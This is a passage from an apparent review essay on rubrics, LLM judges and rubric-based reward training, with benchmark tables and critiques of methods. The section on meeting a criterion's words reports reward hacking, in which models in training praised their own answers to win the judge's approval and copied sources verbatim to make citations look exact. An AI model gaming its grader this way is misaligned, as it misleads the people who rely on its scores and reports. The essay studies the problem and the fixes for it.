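|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human against AI writing | 99.8 | 100.0 | 67.7 | 7.5 | 39.5 |
| Long pieces, some by AI and some by people | 80.6 | 72.6 | 85.4 | 56.2 | 68.8 |
| AI drafts and edited versions | 72.6 | 56.5 | 41.4 | 37.8 | 40.3 |
| Two human writers | 67.3 | 47.3 | 67.5 | 47.7 | 67.3 |
| AI answers, judged by the public | 51.0 | 48.4 | 59.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
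| Average | 74.3 | 65.0 | 64.3 | 40.9 | 54.3 |

On average, the trained judge is 10 points ahead of o3, the best prompted model, but its lead comes from the first and third rows. On the first row, a program that only detects AI text scored 100 per cent, so a judge could score perfectly by recognising AI writing and marking it down. The third row uses the same kind of pairs as the training data. On the other three rows, the trained judge averages 66 per cent and o3 averages 71.

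A second test provides stronger evidence. Nine professional writers ranked AI drafts and AI revisions of them, so the trained judge couldn't do well just by spotting human text. Writers preferred the version the judge scored higher 55 per cent of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, and 80 per cent of the time when they differed by more than three points. The judge had learned to detect something professional writers care about, though this may mainly be the faults that editors remove from AI prose.

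The two studies found opposite effects of training a judge to give reasons. In LitBench, training a judge to explain its choice before making it lowered accuracy from 78 to 72 per cent, which resembles Wilson and Schooler's finding about jam. But Chakrabarty and colleagues found that a larger Llama model averaged 58 per cent when trained on the pairs alone and 67 per cent when also trained to give reasons. Language models wrote the reasons in both studies, so neither shows what experts' own reasons would add.

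### Newer judges and the human ceiling

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, did use experts' reasons, or at least people's. With only two works to choose from, a judge can easily be right for a bad reason, and ordinary training rewards it anyway. They therefore trained a helper model on 12,000 written human critiques. For each new pair, it lists the points a good critique should make and checks which ones the judge's critique gets right (m), leaves out (u) or gets wrong (e). A judge that picks the preferred work earns a bonus proportional to:

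2m ÷ (2m + u + 2e)

A critique with three points right, one missing and one wrong scores 6 ÷ 9 = 0.67.

Training raised the accuracy of a judge built on Gemma 3 12B from 67.0 to 69.6 per cent on LitBench, and from 59.6 to 65.2 per cent on the public's judgements of AI writing (the last row above). The judge trained on 60,000 pairs of many kinds, including some from LitBench, but its LitBench accuracy was still well below the 78 per cent that a model trained only on Reddit stories had reached. Specialised training seems to matter a lot for predicting Reddit votes.

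The critiques improved more clearly. Without the bonus, 26 per cent of the judge's correct verdicts on general chatbot answers rested on critiques that disagreed with the human ones. With it, the share was 17 per cent. GPT-5.5 decided which critiques disagreed.

Much stronger prompted judges still have trouble with good human prose. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol compared sections of academic papers written by human experts with sections written by the models. They preferred the models' text in 63.5 to 84.6 per cent of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged.

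A judge can't be expected to match people's preferences 100 per cent of the time, because people disagree with each other. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), pairs of expert annotators agreed on which of two stories was better 77 to 85 per cent of the time. If two people agree 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a judge that always gave the consensus verdict would match each of them about 89 per cent of the time. This doesn't show that 78 per cent on LitBench is close to human performance, because agreement depends on how different the paired stories are, and Fein and colleagues didn't measure how often people can pick the Reddit winner.

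### Training on an expert's explanations

Zou and Xu (2026), in *Creative Quality Alignment*, claim to transfer experts' tacit knowledge to a language model with about 100 examples. An interviewer asked a fiction expert to explain particular judgements and kept asking about steps the expert had skipped. Zou and Xu then trained Qwen2.5-7B on the explanations.

They tested it on 20 pairs of options for what should happen next in a story. Using the model's probabilities, they measured how much more strongly the story's context favoured the good option than the bad one. This gap rose from 14.4 to 23.9 (p = 0.041), while 20 factual pairs showed no significant change.

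This is weak evidence. The researchers tested the model at seven points in its training and chose the one with the lowest p-value, and only two of the seven p-values were below 0.05. They also measured the probability the model gave to passages from published fiction. They had said a rise would mean the model had moved closer to good literary writing, but the probability fell, which they attribute to training having narrowed the model's range of outputs. No human judged the model's choices or its writing.

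A strong result would have been evidence that patient questioning can draw out what an expert knows, as it did when Biederman found out where chick sexers look. It wouldn't have shown that models can learn what experts can't say, because this expert had put everything into words for the interviewer.

### Do rubrics assume independent criteria?

Zou and Xu also argue that rubrics rest on a mathematical mistake. In their view, scoring criteria separately and adding the results assumes the criteria are statistically independent, but in fiction a character's psychology shapes the plot, which limits the tone.

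The argument confuses two kinds of independence. Criteria are statistically independent if knowing a work's score on one doesn't help you predict its score on another. A weighted sum doesn't require this, and crude weights even work better when the criteria are positively correlated. A weighted sum does assume the other kind of independence, that an extra point on one criterion is worth the same whatever the other scores are.

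That assumption can fail even when the criteria are statistically independent, as accuracy and kindness were in the four-page example from the formal analysis. Zou and Xu are therefore right that weighted sums leave out interactions, but this is an objection to adding the scores, and other ways of combining them can include some interactions.

Zou and Xu think that requiring experts to report on each criterion separately always distorts their judgement. They had tried a scheme with six main criteria, each divided into smaller ones, and annotators couldn't fit the judgement "this paragraph does not work as a whole" under any of them. Sadler's markers had similar trouble. But Zou and Xu give no figures for the failure, and it doesn't show that other schemes would fail too.

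### Adding a scored example to the rubric

A judge model can also learn from an expert's example without training. *Xpertbench* (2026), a test of professional tasks from ByteDance, gives most tasks 15 to 40 weighted yes-or-no criteria. For each task in the scored subset, an expert marks GPT-5's answer on every criterion and writes the reasons, and senior experts check the marks. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the task, the criteria and this marked answer before it scores another model's answer.

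If a criterion is "analyses the main risks to cash flow", an example shows how much analysis the expert expected, much as sample work does for human markers.

The judge's rate of agreement with experts exceeded its rate of disagreement by 52 percentage points. If every comparison counted as one or the other, that means 76 per cent agreement. The paper reports that this is significantly better than judging without an example, but gives no score for that condition, so the size of the gain is unknown. The method also requires experts to mark an answer for every task, and the scored subset covers only 245 of the 1,346 tasks.

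In the earlier table, five examples without a rubric raised GPT-4o's average from 41 to 54 per cent, and adding more didn't help further. Its accuracy on pairs by two human writers rose from 48 to 67 per cent, equal to the trained judge's, but it hardly improved on AI drafts and their edited versions. A few examples may be enough to correct how a model interprets the question, but not to teach it to notice small differences.

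### Turning preferences back into criteria

If a model can learn expert judgement from examples, perhaps someone can work out what it learned and write it down. Roy and colleagues, whose tests of reworded rubrics appear in the previous section, start from 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers. For each pair, a model lists 5 to 15 differences between the two answers. A program then merges similar entries, which reduced 3,151 candidates to 20 criteria on one collection.

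Judges using these criteria predicted people's preferences on new pairs 65.0 per cent of the time. Two answers often differed on some criteria, such as length, but these differences did not favour the answer people preferred. Selecting only criteria on which the preferred answer usually scored higher raised accuracy to 68.6 per cent. Five other methods reached between 67.5 and 68.7 per cent.

These figures don't show how much of a trained judge's skill the criteria capture, because a prompted judge already knows a good deal about quality. On one smaller judge, the selected criteria did worse than no rubric at all. A fair test would use one model and one set of pairs throughout:

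share recovered = (accuracy with criteria − accuracy without) ÷ (accuracy after training − accuracy without)

On one of the collections that Roy and colleagues used, Li and colleagues' Gemma judge scored 71.3 per cent before training and 77.7 per cent after. If recovered criteria had raised the untrained judge's score to 74.5 per cent, they would have provided half the gain from training. Roy and colleagues compared rubrics with one another but not with a trained reward model, so their results can't show what share of that gain recovered criteria would provide.

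*Aligning Autoresearch* optimised rubrics to match human experts, which reversed the model judges' preference for AI-written sections. At least part of the difference between the experts' verdicts and the models' could therefore be put into words, although a rubric that merely listed typical features of AI prose might have had the same effect.

Researchers can also look for criteria inside the reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) splits a model's internal activity into many features and uses GPT-4o to describe the texts that activate each one. One feature responds to passages about privacy, respect and responsible communication, and its activity rises with human preference. *SparseRM* (2025) reports that a small model using only such features is about as accurate as ordinary reward models. But a feature's description may be much vaguer than the feature.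 To test whether the descriptions are enough to judge by, researchers would have to give them to a fresh judge and measure its accuracy.

Naming the right criterion may not help if the judge misapplies it. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) studied two families of models before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When asked which of two stories was more creative, the raw models passed a basic check that every assistant version failed.

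### Quality, or cues that go with it?

A trained judge that agrees with experts may have learned to recognise what makes writing good, or it may, like Sibley's man without taste, have learned cues that happened to go with good writing in its training pairs. Length was one such cue on Reddit. Without the step that balanced lengths, Fein and colleagues' reward model strongly preferred the longer story in most cases. Fein and colleagues knew to check for length, but there may be other cues that nobody has thought of.

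Testing on more pairs from the same source can't separate these explanations, because the cues will still work there. A better test uses pairs in which a cue favours the worse text. For a judge trained on edits of AI prose, these could be pairs in which experts preferred the AI passage to the human one. The human-against-AI pairs in the table include no such cases, since the detector's perfect score means that the human text was always preferred.

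Another option is to hold the obvious cues constant. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) includes 263 pairs of creative pieces matched for length and free of grammatical and factual errors. Eleven professional evaluators scored them for creativity, style and emotional resonance after eight hours of practice with a rubric. A judge that had learned only to prefer long, correct prose would do no better than chance on these pairs.

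When Chakrabarty and colleagues applied experts' edits to a paragraph one at a time, each edit raised the trained judge's median score by 0.2 points. A judge of quality should respond this way, but the test needs a control with pointless edits. If those raised the score just as much, the judge would only be detecting that somebody had revised the text.

The clinic could train a judge on diabetes pages and test it on pages about asthma, and then on consent forms for surgery. A sharp drop in accuracy would suggest that the judge had relied on cues specific to diabetes pages. But diabetes nurses might also be worse at judging consent forms, so the clinic should have them judge the same forms and compare their drop in accuracy with the judge's.

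## Rubrics in use: revising criteria and training models on them

Sadler wanted students to judge answers first and then draw their criteria from them. People who write rubrics for language models often end up doing the same, even when they meant to settle the criteria beforehand.

### Criteria that change during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine people create a rubric, all of whom build products with language models. GPT-3.5 had listed up to three well-known people or things mentioned in each of 100 tweets, with a sentence about each person or thing. Participants had up to 40 minutes to produce yes-or-no criteria for these lists while thinking aloud. They used a program called EvalGen, which suggests criteria for the user to edit and writes several automatic checks for each criterion. Meanwhile, the user marks a sample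 of answers good or bad, and the program keeps the checks that best match those marks.

Participants needed criteria to grade, but they worked out their criteria by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Some participants added a criterion when they met a new kind of bad answer, and some reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Five of the nine did both. Two people, for example, at first failed any list that contained something other than a proper noun, but later accepted lists made up mostly of proper nouns.

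Adding a criterion for a newly noticed fault looks like learning, but relaxing "all" to "most" is harder to interpret. The two participants may have realised their rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could manage. If the clinic reads fifty pages full of jargon and decides a little jargon is acceptable, that decision will not help patients understand the jargon.

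Drift also revealed that people meant different things by the same criterion. All participants wanted a rule against hashtags. One meant that "#Nike" shouldn't produce an entry for Nike at all, while another wanted the entry without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol, so it matched the second person's marks but not the first's.

The study was small and short, and the criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because the changes depended on which answers people had seen, and a new model would make new mistakes. They compare the process to how courts keep interpreting a law as new cases arrive.

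Later work shows that criteria fixed in advance can still be very useful. In RubricBench, LLM judges did much better with experts' criteria than with their own, even though the experts hadn't seen the answers. Other projects have used language models to revise the criteria, often while those criteria are being used to train another model.

### From criterion scores to a change in the model

In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a number called a reward, and changes so that whatever earned a high reward becomes more likely. This works well in mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, extended it to open-ended answers:

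1. The model receives a prompt, such as "My blood sugar is normal now. Do I still need the tablets?", and writes several answers. Gunjal and colleagues used 16.
2. An LLM judge checks each answer against every criterion in a rubric for that prompt.
3. A program adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets and divides by the total weight. This gives a reward between 0 and 1.
4. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
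5. An update to the model's parameters makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less so.

Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important criteria 0.7 and optional criteria 0.3. For example, a rubric might treat telling the patient to keep taking the tablets as essential, explaining why as important, and giving a number to call as optional.

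| Answer | Criteria met | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three | 1.00 | +1.14 |
| 2 | Tablets, reason | 0.85 | +0.68 |
| 3 | Tablets | 0.50 | −0.38 |
| 4 | Number to call | 0.15 | −1.44 |

Answer 3 gives correct advice, but the update makes that answer less likely because the other answers scored higher on average. If all four answers had met the same criteria, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. A training rubric must therefore list the right criteria and also produce different scores across the answers the model actually writes.

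### A rubric or a single score

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on about 20,000 medical prompts, and did the same with science prompts. Other models wrote the rubrics from a reference answer to each question. For comparison, the researchers trained the model on a single score from 1 to 10 that the judge gave without a rubric. The best rubric method scored up to 31 per cent higher than this baseline on the medical test HealthBench and 7 per cent higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Both figures are relative gains, not percentage points.

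In the best method, the judge read all the criteria and then made a holistic judgement, giving one overall score from 1 to 10 instead of using the weighted sum in step 3. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weighted sums more brittle, though easier to interpret. They also tried using one general list for every prompt, with criteria such as "response contains correct information", and it did worse than rubrics written for each question.

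A smaller experiment, which used training prompts from HealthBench itself, helps separate the effect of the criteria from the effect of the reference answers. The judge gave one overall score in every row.

| What guided the judge | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the question | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
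| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9 |
| A physicians' rubric | 34.8 |

One example of a good answer helped about as much as a list of criteria written without an example. Criteria based on an example worked best, which fits Jonsson and Svingby's findings on human markers and sample work. In another test, removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional changed the score only from 37.2 to 38.8. This small effect is consistent with Dawes's work on weights.

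Few people will read 20,000 rubrics closely. Gunjal and colleagues print one as an example that rewards an answer for explaining how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The word seems to be a misspelling of "emulsifiers" repeated from the question.

### What a high score on HealthBench shows

*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains about 110,000 prompts, each with a rubric written by a model. The medical and writing rubrics average more than 30 criteria. The researchers first trained Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, to imitate high-scoring answers by GPT-5.1. They then used reinforcement learning on rubric scores, separately for each subject. On HealthBench, the medical version's score rose from 22.8 to 69.3, above the 67.2 the paper reports for GPT-5.

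The starting figure makes the rise look larger than it is, because it comes from the raw model, before any training as an assistant. The developer's assistant version scored 46.7, so ordinary training would account for about half of the rise. GPT-5's score comes from published reports, so the two models may not have taken the test under the same conditions. Still, a gain of 22.6 points over the assistant version is large, and copying GPT-5.1 can't explain most of it, because imitation alone brought the model to 44.4, while reinforcement learning alone brought it to 66.2.

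It is less clear what the model learned. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria and models wrote RubricHub's, but both are lists of specific points for an LLM judge to check. Training on one such list could teach a model to ask about warning signs, which is good medicine, but it could also teach the model to mention everything that might be on a list. A score based on the same kind of list won't show which of these the model learned.

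The model may have learned to write what rubric judges reward, or it may write good answers from limited knowledge. Its scores on other tests are consistent with either explanation. On ResearchQA, where a judge grades long answers by rubric, the science version of the model scored 86.2 and GPT-5 scored 77.6. RubricHub includes prompts from the same collection. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test, the science version scored 58.5 and GPT-5 scored 85.7, but such a test can't measure how well a model explains something to a patient.

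The choice of criteria matters. When Li and colleagues kept Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions but replaced the rubrics with their own, the HealthBench score after training rose from 47.7 to 62.1. The new rubrics may describe good medical advice better, or they may just resemble HealthBench's more closely. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* showed that a model can improve on its training criteria while getting much worse on physicians' criteria. RubricHub's model did not have this problem, and its score on physicians' criteria rose. As a further check, doctors could compare its answers with those of the assistant version without seeing any rubric or knowing which model wrote which answer.

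### Good answers and excellent ones

Rubrics are better at separating poor answers from acceptable ones than good answers from excellent ones. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that criteria people had written for a particular question were better than coarser ones at picking a good answer over a deliberately bad one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Chasing the Tail* that choosing between two strong answers is much harder.

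The researchers had GPT-4.1 write a rubric for each prompt without seeing any answers. GPT-4.1 also compared pairs of answers directly, and the researchers checked how often the answer it preferred also scored higher on the rubric. This happened for 66.2 per cent of pairs from a weak model and 40.3 per cent of pairs from a stronger one. Ties counted as failures, so the lower figure doesn't mean agreement was worse than chance.

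GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and made the comparisons, so a difference in taste between judges can't explain why the two disagreed. It often preferred one answer to another for reasons missing from its own rubric. Some of the failures may also have come from mistakes in checking the criteria.

Arithmetic explains part of the difference. A criterion helps choose between two answers only if one meets it and the other doesn't. If each answer has probability p of meeting it, independently, this happens with probability 2p(1 − p). For weak answers with p = 0.5, that is 0.50. For strong answers with p = 0.95, it is 0.095, and about 37 per cent of the time none of the criteria in a ten-item rubric of this kind will separate the two answers. The criteria that come to mind first are usually the basic requirements, which strong answers nearly always meet.

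Scoring mistakes among the best answers also do the most damage in training. In the standard theory, training multiplies the probability of an answer with reward r by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. With β = 0.1, the factor for an answer with a reward of 1.0 is about 148 times as large as for one with a reward of 0.5. If the rubric gives its top scores to the wrong answers, training moves the model towards those answers. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, with a moderate amount of training, a reward that correctly ranks only the top tenth of answers can do nearly as well as a perfect one.

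Their remedy is to show GPT-4.1 two strong answers, ask what distinguishes them, and add that to the rubric. In one case, two answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. After four such comparisons per prompt, agreement on the stronger pairs rose from 40.3 to 49.2 per cent. In the health experiment, a model trained on the original rubrics beat a fixed opponent 21.7 per cent of the time, while one trained on rubrics revised using a more varied set of strong answers won 34.4 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1 also judged these contests, so the gain mainly shows that the revised rubrics conveyed more of GPT-4.1's own preferences. The trained model's HealthBench score also rose, from 30.0 to 35.1.

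Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, blame the practice of scoring each answer separately and adding up the points. Their program lists how two answers differ, then writes weighted criteria for that pair. The judge compares the answers on each criterion, from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better), and the program takes the weighted average. If the clinic's first page is slightly better on a criterion with weight 3 and much worse on one with weight 2, the average is (3 × 1 − 2 × 2) ÷ 5 = −0.2, so the second page wins. This is close to comparative judgement with the reasons written down. Jia and colleagues report that the method outperformed strong open reward models on four collections of comparisons. But because each rubric is written after the answers it compares, writers can't consult it beforehand to see what the judge will look for.

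### Meeting the words of a criterion

A model in training tends to exploit any gap between a criterion and the quality it stands for, which researchers call reward hacking. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes models that learned to praise their own answers. An answer might say that the advice below was the most relevant, and the judge would often accept that it was relevant. Models that write research reports can similarly copy passages word for word from their sources, which makes the citations look exact.

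When Zhang and colleagues prolonged training on the original rubrics, performance peaked early and then fell quickly, both in GPT-4.1's comparisons and on the benchmarks. Better rubrics delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

Penalties work only if somebody thinks of the fault beforehand and the judge recognises it. Li and colleagues got a lower HealthBench score with penalties in the rubric (63.2) than without (66.2), and they attribute the difference to the judge's poor accuracy on negative criteria.

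Rezaei and colleagues instead add criteria as new faults appear. At each step, the current model and an earlier version answer the same prompt. Another model compares eight pairs of these answers and turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new, weighted criteria. About eight remain after duplicates are removed, and these are added to the human-written ones for that update. The researchers report gains of up to 8 per cent over training on fixed rubrics. Their own test sets used only the original kind of human-written criteria, so those results were not scored on criteria generated during training.

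They also prove that the error in an update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. The proof assumes that true quality is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, which is one of the points in dispute. It also covers only criteria that are part of true quality. If the clinic added the criterion "uses the patient's first name" and patients didn't care about that, the bound would give no reason to expect better pages.

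In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write research reports, revising the rubrics as training went on. Some criteria, based on an initial web search, stay in place throughout. At every step, GPT-4.1 reads several of the model's reports along with the sources it found, and writes criteria for new strengths and for faults such as copying. The program then drops any added criterion on which all the reports score the same, and keeps those on which the scores vary most. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average on four tests from 53.9 to 65.6, just above the 64.9 scored by OpenAI's research system. Those averages reflect the whole stage of training, so they don't isolate the effect of revising the criteria.

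Keeping the criteria on which scores vary most makes sense for training, since a criterion that every answer meets contributes nothing to the advantages. But variation is a poor guide to importance. If every page the clinic's model writes includes advice to keep taking the tablets, the program would drop the criterion for that advice unless it was one of the permanent ones. It could then keep a criterion about paragraph length because the pages differ on it. If the model later began writing that patients should stop taking their tablets, the clinic would depend on GPT-4.1 to detect the change.

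### Where the new criteria come from

In all these projects, a new criterion came from a person or model that looked at answers and found a difference the list had missed. Shankar's participants noticed bad answers before they had a rule against them, and GPT-4.1 preferred answers for reasons absent from its own rubric. This supports Sadler's view that judgement comes before the criteria. Jia and colleagues' system also uses human judgement to select revisions. A program adds, deletes or rewords the general guidelines for writing rubrics, and keeps the versions that lead to verdicts best matching about 2,000 human choices. For particular subjects, people read the failures and revise the guidelines themselves.

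But applying a criterion can take less skill than noticing the difference it describes. Once a physician has written "calls for urgent imaging", a much weaker judge can check whether an answer does so. Gunjal and colleagues had models of various sizes score pairs of medical answers, one approved by practitioners and one altered to be worse. Rubrics improved every model's choices, and the smallest models gained the most. With a written criterion, a weaker judge can therefore use part of what a better judge saw, much as novices did with the diagram of the chick's bump.

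Constantly revising criteria during training is also weaker evidence against them than the same revision by a human marker would be. Training rewards a model for exploiting any gap in the list, so it produces faults that nobody had reason to mention before, such as essays that praise their own relevance.

A developer could separate the two causes by stopping the training and continuing to revise the rubric on a fixed collection of answers. If useful new criteria soon ran out, the earlier revisions were mostly a response to the model's changing behaviour. If judges kept finding important differences that no criterion covered, the list was incomplete from the start. A new criterion would count as useful only if it improved predictions of which answers experts prefer, tested on answers that nobody had used to write it.
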